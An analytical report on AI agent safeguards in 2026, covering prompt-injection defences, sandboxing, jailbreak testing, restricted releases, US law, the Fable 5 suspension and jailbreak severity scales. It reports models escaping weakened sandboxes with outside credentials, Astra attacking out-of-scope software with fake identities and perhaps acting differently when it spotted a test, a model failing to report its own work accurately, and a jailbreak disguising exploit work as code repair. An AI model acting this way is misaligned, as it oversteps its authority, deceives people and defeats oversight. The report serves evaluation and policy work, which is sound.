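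A confirmation is also more useful if it shows users exactly what they are approving. Blockchain News describes an OpenAI safeguard called Safe Url, which detects when an agent is about to send sensitive information from a conversation to a third party. The user sees the information and has to agree before it is sent, or else the system blocks the transfer. The software still has to detect that data is leaving, but this is easier than deciding whether a web page is meant to manipulate the model.

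#### Warnings and previews

Developers often release an agent first as a preview, with a warning about the remaining risks. When auto mode was a research preview on Anthropic's Team plan, the company recommended using it in isolated environments. In *Claude Code, Cowork and Codex #6*, Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that he would run it without a sandbox anyway because he had "things to do". A warning does little to reduce the risk if informed users ignore it for convenience, although it makes clear that they accepted the risk.

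Previews are better at revealing accidents than attacks, because accidents happen in ordinary use. For example, Anthropic's own staff use auto mode by default, and it stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public site after an upload had failed. Attackers have little reason to target a small preview and may wait until the product has many more users, so five months without a known attack would be weak evidence about what happens after a general release.

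### Limiting what the agent can do

The main alternative to detecting injections is to limit the harm a successful one can do. Rehberger argues that auto mode is no substitute for isolating and monitoring an agent. Willison agrees that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent when an attack is a real possibility. They recommend restricting the agent's network connections and keeping passwords and other credentials out of its reach.

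OpenAI makes a similar argument by comparing an agent with a support worker whose employer caps the refunds they can give. If an agent can refund up to $5,000 per message and 1% of 1,000 hostile messages get through, the company loses up to $50,000. A filter ten times better would reduce the maximum loss to $5,000, while a $50 cap with the original filter would reduce it to $500. The cap also limits losses from attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

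The cap makes the agent less useful. If 400 legitimate refunds a month exceed $50 and each takes an employee five minutes, the company pays for about 33 hours of work a month that the agent could have done. Caps also work better against some harms than others. A company can limit a refund to $50, but once an agent has leaked a password, a cap on the agent's actions can't limit what the attacker does with it.

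Isolating coding agents can prevent much of this harm. However, gu-log (2026), summarising an Anthropic engineering post, notes that users have to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and that anything requiring access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Programmers often need both, for example to download a library or test a program against a live service, and each exception gives an attacker another possible route.

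Users also loosen restrictions. In June 2026, almost half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had created rules letting it run some commands without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, so it is an improvement for people who would otherwise have no checks. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval is much less relevant to people who could use a sandbox, because they can combine it with auto mode.

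Willison, in *136 posts tagged "claude-code"*, describes making isolation less awkward by keeping the agent outside the sandbox and running only the code it executes inside. This limits what hostile code can reach, but it doesn't protect any email account or other service that the agent can use directly.

A sandbox also has to withstand the agent inside it. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These escapes didn't involve prompt injection, and a properly built sandbox should be harder to escape, but they show that isolation can fail, particularly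 if a capable agent finds credentials left within reach.

Some agents can't be isolated without losing their purpose. An assistant that answers email has to read messages from strangers, search private correspondence and send replies, and removing any of these abilities would make it safer but much less useful. Microsoft's FIDES is an attempt to keep more of that usefulness through information flow control, which tracks where data came from and applies fixed rules to what the agent may do with it. PYMNTS reports that the method is meant to block indirect injections deterministically, without relying on a classifier to recognise them. Strict rules can still interfere with legitimate work, such as when a user wants the agent to act on instructions in a colleague's email.

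Where the task allows, limiting an agent's access by design protects better than relying on detection. A coding agent, for example, can work on a copy of a project without live passwords. A general browser agent needs broader access, so its developer has to rely more on detection and on confirmations for the most damaging actions. The developer should also test this agent more thoroughly, since fewer barriers remain if detection fails.

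### Who bears the risk

A developer can expect to share the blame if its model helps someone build a weapon, but the loss from a prompt injection usually falls on a single user or employer, who may not know what caused it. The developer also benefits when an agent works longer without interruption. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more code changes. Users benefit too, but an agent left alone for hours also reads more unchecked material.

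Anthropic exposes itself to some of the same risk. Willison (2026) reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Anthropic staff told him almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. But an AI company has security specialists and monitoring that a freelance programmer lacks.

When Anthropic changed the default in August, it left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review it. Individual subscribers and small teams, who are less likely to have anyone to review it, got the new default first. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the same plans, and that it would email Enterprise administrators before the default reached their organisations. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, so users who leave an agent running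 for hours have to decide in advance which changes need their review.

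## Choosing between full release, restricted access and delay

Besides fully releasing or cancelling a model, a developer that isn't satisfied with its safeguards can offer the model to a few organisations, release it to everyone but restrict its riskiest uses to vetted customers, or wait until the safeguards improve. Developers took all three of these approaches in 2026.

| Model | Capability level | Safeguard result | Form of release | Stated reason |
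|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Finds and exploits serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers | No jailbreak test cited as a reason | Selected organisations only, at first about 50 and later about 200 | The model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High in cybersecurity | Universal jailbreaks in every round of UK AISI's tests, known before release | General, after a limited preview | OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough |
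| GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak prompts, known before release | General, with advanced cyber work kept for vetted testers | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Better than earlier models in some respects | No jailbreak test cited as a reason | Withheld | Didn't stay reliably within its authorised scope |
| Grok 4.5 | No level on OpenAI's scale | 448 universal jailbreaks, about $58 each to find at random, known only after release | General | None that covers this result |
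| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No level on OpenAI's scale | 249 universal jailbreaks, about $278 each to find at random, known only after release | General | None that covers this result |

FAR.AI attacked Grok and Gemini on their developers' own servers after customers could already use them, so its results can't have influenced the launches. This only partly excuses the companies, because most of the techniques were public and either company could have afforded the same search before launch. SpaceXAI's own low jailbreak figure for Grok 4.5 shows that a company can also test a model and miss the problem.

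No developer in the table publicly withheld a model because it did badly on a jailbreak test. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview in April because of what the model could do, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The closest case to a release held up by weak safeguards is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld because of how the model behaved. Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, a Vietnamese report based on AFP, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on keeping to its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done.

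### The Astra release

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. In response, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. It had already stopped some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, although Astra wasn't involved in that.

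Over the following weeks, OpenAI's experts watched Astra attack well-protected software without giving it any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category. OpenAI adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the higher level, although it could have used this evidence to argue for the lower one.

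OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1 and released it on September 3, after preparing for the designation for almost four weeks. It said it had delayed "parts of Astra's development and release" over several weeks but gave no original launch date, so outsiders can't calculate the length of the delay.

#### The refusal figures

Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak prompts, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is much too large to be chance, with 95% confidence intervals of 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol.

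The comparison is still biased in Astra's favor because the prompts targeted earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that those models' low scores are expected for this reason. A new set of prompts aimed at Astra might produce a much smaller difference.

Cybersecurity, the one domain that OpenAI rates as Critical, was also the worst of Astra's five results in this test. Astra refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of prompts in the biology and violence categories. The classifiers around the model therefore have to catch more prompts in cybersecurity, and the refusal test didn't include them.

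#### Outside tests of the safeguards

Four private red-teaming organisations attacked Astra with its safeguards running. They could see which stage had blocked each attempt, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, an attack had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model able to do the work, which the testers measured with a benchmark for writing exploits. This is a sensible definition of a serious jailbreak, but narrower jailbreaks could exist even if none meets it. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. The company added mitigations and says it is still testing them.

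SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested the biology safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol, but Astra also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. Astra gave substantive answers to the rest of the requests it should have refused, about one in six, though SecureBio noted when testing Sol that such answers vary in risk.

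OpenAI's system card for Astra lists no government tester for the misuse safeguards. The omission is conspicuous because UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 before their release. There was also a precedent for involving governments, since OpenAI has described joint red teaming of its biological safeguards under its agreements with UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The card's contents list puts AISI's work on Astra under alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) and monitorability (whether overseers can follow its reasoning). The card summarises a longer internal report, which may contain more. On the public evidence, Astra may have done better than its predecessors partly because UK AISI, which had broken their safeguards, did not attack Astra's.

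AISI published a worrying result about Astra on September 28, more than three weeks after the release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. In these attacks, Astra planted malicious code in open-source projects, sometimes using fake identities to deceive their developers. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, so the test doesn't show whether a malicious user could get past them. AISI also warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

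AISI's result bears on OpenAI's other requirement for a Critical model, that its safeguards contain harmful actions nobody asked for. OpenAI's own test had been more reassuring. When OpenAI planted tempting targets outside the assigned task, Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI had warned that Astra's result came from two planted targets and didn't show how it would act elsewhere. AISI's result makes that warning look justified, and it means the release relies more heavily on the classifiers and monitoring working as intended.

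### Restricting the model or restricting its uses

Anthropic limits all use of Mythos Preview to organisations selected for Project Glasswing, its early-access programme. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic expanded access from roughly 50 organisations to 200 on June 2. OpenAI released Astra broadly but at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to extend that access to vetted defenders through an access level called Daybreak Blue.

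Daybreak Blue makes a large difference to what a user can do:

| Task | Astra with standard access | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit, to check that a flaw is real | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Authorised attacks on a client's systems | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of advanced cyber work. Organisations apply on behalf of their teams, and individuals verify their identity. Individual members must also turn on extra account security, which makes it harder for a criminal to take over a trusted account. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, the model refuses most of the dual-use cyber work it normally allows.

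An outsider can't jailbreak Mythos Preview without first getting into an approved organisation's account. With Astra, anyone with an ordinary account can try to jailbreak the model into doing the work that OpenAI reserves for Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's restriction therefore depends entirely on its safeguards, whereas Anthropic's would still keep most attackers out if every classifier failed. If a developer's safeguards have tested badly, limiting access to the whole model is the more reliable choice.

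Restricted access also harms defenders far more. A few hundred organisations are a tiny share of those that need to find flaws in their systems, and small hospitals and local utilities are unlikely to be among the first to get access. Someone also has to choose who gets it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who worries that a government role in the choice could be used against companies in conflict with the administration.

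Restricted access can also be a step towards a general release. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, two months after limiting access to Mythos Preview, and relied on a wide safety margin. This suggests that Anthropic was willing to sell very capable models widely once it trusted its safeguards.

### What pushes developers one way or the other

The severity of the possible harm has the clearest effect on this choice. OpenAI's September releases are a useful comparison because the company and the test stayed the same. OpenAI accepted a weaker result from GPT-6 Sol, which it thought could do less damage than Astra. It treats GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model added on September 22, as High in cybersecurity, one level below Astra. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of the cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with Astra's 91.5%, and OpenAI released it with the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6 Sol.

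Complaints about blocked work seem to affect how developers adjust safeguards after launch more than whether they launch. OpenAI and Anthropic both evidently preferred annoying customers for a while to delaying a model. OpenAI predicted that Astra's safeguards would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", including in work that doesn't look related to cybersecurity, and released the model anyway. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and loosened the classifier two months later.

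There is little evidence on computing cost. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "significant compute cost" for checking Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, but gives no figure. OpenAI paid this cost for its most capable model, but a company with smaller margins might not, particularly since customers can't easily see how much monitoring a product has. The monitor may also intervene too late to prevent harm, because it runs alongside the agent, and for some requests from outside software it can only send an alert.

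A company's concern for its reputation is difficult to separate from its concern about safety. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in the month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after further incidents in which its agents got into US government websites and an Australian health statistics portal. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, makes the same connection. But a company also learns from an incident what its models do, so one that cared only about safety might have acted at the same times.

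The influence of liability is even harder to see, since no developer in the table gave it as a reason. In principle, someone harmed with a jailbroken model could sue its developer for negligence, but would have to show that the weak safeguard caused the harm. The developer's own red-teaming report could then become evidence that it had known about the weakness. This gives developers a reason to fix the weaknesses testers find, but also to limit testing and keep fewer records.

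Companies discuss competition more openly than any other pressure. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to a rival's release, and Anthropic cited competition when it gave up its best-known safety commitment.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if a safeguard failed. Under its new policy, the company no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

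Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company may make the world less safe. If the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also said that it had expected governments to act sooner, and that tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold.

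A rule to stop at a certain level works badly if nobody can tell whether the model has reached it. One way to handle this, as in OpenAI's "cannot rule out" announcement about Astra, is to treat an uncertain result as if the model had reached that level.

Critics objected that the pledge was useful because it would bind the company when stopping was expensive. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Time magazine that without fixed tripwires, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A company can also nearly always find a competitor close enough to justify continuing, and if every leading developer reasons this way, none of them will stop.

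Later events partly support both sides. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview two months after dropping the pledge, so it could still hold a model back voluntarily. But this restricted only who could use a finished model, while the pledge had also covered development. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer and then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, although its rivals hadn't promised to wait. These short or partial stops show that competition doesn't make every pause impossible, but they don't show that a company could pause for a year.

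I think the competition argument justifies a narrower change than the one Anthropic made. It is an argument against stopping research indefinitely while others continue, but a much weaker one against delaying the general release of one model, because a developer can reserve a model for its own safety research, or for a few hundred trusted organisations, without selling it to everyone. Anthropic could have kept a firm commitment on release and dropped only its commitment on development.

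### What US law adds

Most of the main US measures on advanced AI require or encourage developers to share information, and none gives an authority clear power to stop a release because a safeguard tested badly.

#### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump had put off signing the order over worries that it would hold back American companies in their competition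 with China.

The order doesn't allow this framework to be used as authority for mandatory licensing or approval. CADE Project's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* notes that the framework doesn't let the government delay or prevent a release.

The order also focuses on a model's cyber capabilities, which its classified benchmarks measure. Its section on releases doesn't mention testing whether safeguards hold, so two equally capable models would qualify for the same review even if one took seven hours to jailbreak and the other took ten minutes. The government could still test safeguards during its 30 days, but the order doesn't require this or specify what should happen after a bad result.

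Outsiders can't check how the White House's framework for testing AI models works in practice. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold for coverage is classified, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sources told Axios that it covers only closed models and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It therefore leaves out models whose weights anyone can download, even though developers can't patch the safeguards in copies people already have.

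The Next Web argues that the secret benchmarks and the 30-day window amount to a gate in practice, which companies can't publicly challenge. That is plausible for companies that depend on the government's goodwill. Shortly before Mythos Preview came out, the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the label. A developer might therefore delay a release at an official's request even though the order doesn't oblige it to. But the public has no assurance that officials will use this informal pressure against weak safeguards in particular.

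#### Testing by CAISI

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to submit models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The agreements cover the developers of every model in the table above. CAISI can find a jailbreak and report it to the developer, but it can't order the developer to fix it or delay release.

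#### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

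The law punishes misleading the public much more directly than releasing a model with weak safeguards. If an outside team breaks a model's safeguards in an hour, the developer risks a penalty for describing them as unbroken. It probably doesn't risk one for releasing the model anyway, as long as it reports the result accurately and hasn't committed to a stricter standard in its own framework. A developer therefore takes on more legal risk by writing a precise pass mark into its framework than by using a vague phrase such as "sufficiently minimize".

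New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and imposes broadly similar duties. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version left out that prohibition, which was the closest any of these laws came to a release standard.

Illinois law combines disclosure with audits but does not appear to require approval before a release. An outside auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it describes, which a reader of a system card cannot do. But if an audit only checks whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework can pass.

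The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model that breaks the rules.

OpenAI has called for US law to require CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, along with independent audits. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI probably has business motives as well as real safety concerns, because large companies can afford such reviews more easily than small ones and cheap Chinese models might fail to qualify. If Congress made testing mandatory, it would also have to decide how badly a safeguard can fail before the developer must delay release, and who makes that judgement.

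## Responding to a jailbreak found after release

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its launch, because researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic considered the finding minor, while a senior official accused the company of recklessness. Neither side could cite an accepted scale for rating jailbreaks or a rule for when a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model.

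### The steps of a response

The industry has not agreed on a common procedure either. A sensible one would have eight steps, most of which Anthropic took or promised to take with Fable 5.

1. The developer receives the report. This requires a channel that outsiders can find, and staff who can tell an urgent report from a complaint about a rude answer. Anthropic is creating a team to watch its main jailbreak channels around the clock.
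2. It reproduces the jailbreak on the version customers use, with every safeguard running. One failed attempt proves little, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a technique works one time in ten, ten independent attempts have a 35% chance of missing it, and 30 attempts still have a 4% chance.
3. It rates the severity. Staff try the technique on other requests to see how much it unlocks, and compare the answers with what an attacker could get elsewhere.
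4. It contains the damage while it works on a lasting fix. It can tighten a classifier's threshold, send a whole category of requests to a less capable model, or ban accounts that use the technique. It should also search its logs for anyone who used the technique before the report arrived.
5. It patches the weakness. Training on many variations of the technique makes it less likely that the patch will stop only the reported wording.
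6. It retests the system with the reported technique and new variations, with older jailbreaks that the patch may have let back in, and with ordinary requests that it may now block by mistake. The person who reported the jailbreak should get a chance to attack the patched version.
7. It tells those affected. They include the reporter, customers whose work the patch will interrupt, governments if the harm is serious, and other developers whose models may have the same weakness.
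8. It decides whether to restrict the model or withdraw it.

If a jailbreak is severe and containment isn't working, the developer should restrict access before it has a patch. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that somebody is using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity.

Developers can also disagree with the people who report jailbreaks about whether there is anything to fix. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a hacker who claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after launch. Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. Such claims are harder to check with Fable 5 because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so an alarming answer may have come from that weaker model. A developer that has published what its safeguards should block, as Anthropic later did with its four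 categories, can at least explain why it rejects a claim.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9. On the same day it gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* explains that the researchers had presented a security exercise as ordinary code repair.

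Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House on Thursday, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which draws on Politico's reporting. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* says it is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests for the White House or for itself.

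Senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told them the problem was limited and specific. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

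#### The government's concern

The government has published little of its evidence, so its case comes mostly from unnamed officials, who told reporters that the model's protections might not be strong enough and that the model could pose security risks. Semafor reported that the government also suspected a group linked to China had already used the same jailbreak, though the basis for this suspicion was unclear. Anthropic replied that officials had never mentioned Chinese access in their talks, and that it blocks its products inside China.

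Anthropic's conduct, as well as the jailbreak, seems to have contributed to the export controls. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's view that the company's response to the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. Another account quotes a senior White House official as calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove the model and had no prior warning of a national security threat. These accounts are compatible if officials spent a day asking for a withdrawal without explaining exactly what they feared.

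There was a reasonable case for caution. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. An official who had just learned that those safeguards could fail couldn't quickly find out how much else an attacker might get the model to do.

The order still addressed that worry poorly. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a British security researcher lost access. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, who studies conflict and cooperation between states, called the order "not well thought-out" in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law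 firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A developer that prepares narrower ways to restrict a model has more choices when it has to act within hours.

#### The patch and the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 came back online on July 1 after nearly three weeks.

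The new classifier's block rate of over 99% applies only to the reported technique. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give some information, but too little to help an attacker. The company gave no comparable figure for variations of the technique, which an attacker would try next. It also didn't say how much more often the classifier now flags harmless coding and debugging requests, which interrupts programmers' work.

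Anthropic had the new version tested outside the company. It reports that researchers at CAISI examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if Anthropic's summary is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had led it to impose the controls.

### Whether weaker models could do the same

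Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as previously known and relatively simple, and said that other public models could find them without a bypass. By the end of June, Anthropic had tested this more widely and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, all identified the same flaws. Every model it tried could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

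This is good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the technique. Those outputs may be harmless, but Anthropic still has to find out whether the same technique unlocks more dangerous capabilities. A tester would use it on software with flaws that otherwise only Mythos 5 can find, and check whether the jailbroken Fable 5 finds them too. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe a test of that kind.

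The exploit code also weakens Anthropic's description of the case as borderline. The company's June 12 statement mentioned only the identification of flaws, and the exploit appeared in the later account. Anthropic's list of categories, published afterwards, includes developing exploits as a high-risk use that the classifiers should block, so by that list the safeguards failed in at least one case. The failure gave an attacker little, however, because a much weaker model could write the same code. Both judgements can be right, but a developer needs to decide before an incident whether to base its response on the category of use or on what an attacker gains.

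Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was "minor" at most, though it acknowledged knowing very little about the details. Public evidence supports calling the jailbreak minor, but nobody outside Anthropic has published a full test of the technique.

### Whether the same standard would halt all releases

Anthropic also argued that a government policy of recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The factual premise is sound, because no current safeguard is fully robust and such a policy would therefore leave no capable model on the market.

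It's much less clear that the government was applying that rule. It never published a standard, and the officials' accounts suggest it acted on a combination of conditions that few releases would meet: an unusually capable model, a demonstrated bypass, possible hostile use and a developer that wouldn't take the model down while people investigated. A demand for perfect safeguards is also hard to reconcile with the government's decision to lift the controls after Anthropic had blocked one technique, because the company still expected people to find others.

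Other releases slowed but did not stop. Techzine reported that OpenAI, apparently alarmed by what had happened to Anthropic, was releasing GPT-5.6 in stages. OpenAI made the model generally available in July, even though UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. The government evidently didn't apply a no-jailbreak standard across the industry. This weakens Anthropic's prediction but strengthens its complaint about fairness, since a model with worse known jailbreaks reached the public.

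Repeated suspensions could still cause much of the damage that Anthropic warned about. If testers found one such jailbreak a month and each led to an 18-day suspension, the model would be offline about 60% of the time, and few businesses would build on it. A workable rule must therefore separate jailbreaks that justify a suspension from those a developer can patch while the model stays available.

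Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The order met few of those conditions, and came only ten days after the president signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework. But a slow statutory process would do little against a jailbreak that criminals were already using. A law could, for example, allow a short emergency suspension and require the government to show the developer its evidence within days.

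### Anthropic's severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant four, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

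The person rating a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work. A technique that produces many wrong answers scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.
- Breadth is how many kinds of target or task the same technique works on. One that works on a single flaw scores zero.
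- Ease of weaponization is how little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack, once the attacker knows it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization measure different skills. A jailbreak that gives excellent help to a professional hacker but works only for someone very good at prompting language models would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

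The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level but never lower it, which makes it harder for a developer to play down its own problem. They might raise it if the developer has no foreseeable fix, if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another, or if a single output is severe enough to need a response. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

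A jailbreak's rating can change even when the model stays the same. If a confidential technique appears on a public forum, its discoverability goes from zero to the maximum overnight, so a developer has to rate old reports again when circumstances change.

Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows the same effect in the other direction. The jailbreak would have been severe in 2021 but rates CJS-0 today because it no longer gives an attacker any advantage, even though the model does exactly the same thing in both cases. IT Brief New Zealand notes that, under the draft, a technique can also be severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires, so a jailbreak that makes a known attack much easier can still count as severe.

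In this example, a technique that gets a model to find Log4Shell might also get it to find a flaw that nobody knows about. A rater who tried the technique only on Log4Shell would score it at zero and miss that possibility.

Based on Anthropic's own evidence, Amazon's technique would presumably be rated CJS-0. Anthropic drafted the CJS scale just after an incident in which it needed to show that a jailbreak was minor. The scale may still be sound, but other organisations should test it on cases in which Anthropic has no stake.

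### The Frontier Model Forum's draft

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. The framework also covers cybersecurity, and the Forum intends it for use across companies. Tom's Hardware found it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's proposal but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write it.

| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum's draft |
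|---|---|---|
| Help beyond existing tools | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| Range of tasks | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| Effort needed to find it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| Highest score for capability gain | 4 | 3 |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

The Forum scores every factor from zero to three. For scope, a zero means the jailbreak works for one specific action or target and nobody can adapt it. A three means it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, such as finding flaws and writing malware. The deployment scale runs from a technique that an expert has to steer throughout to one that lets a novice automate an attack with little effort. The discovery scale runs from techniques that take privileged access or a lot of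 money to find, to ones that anybody can look up.

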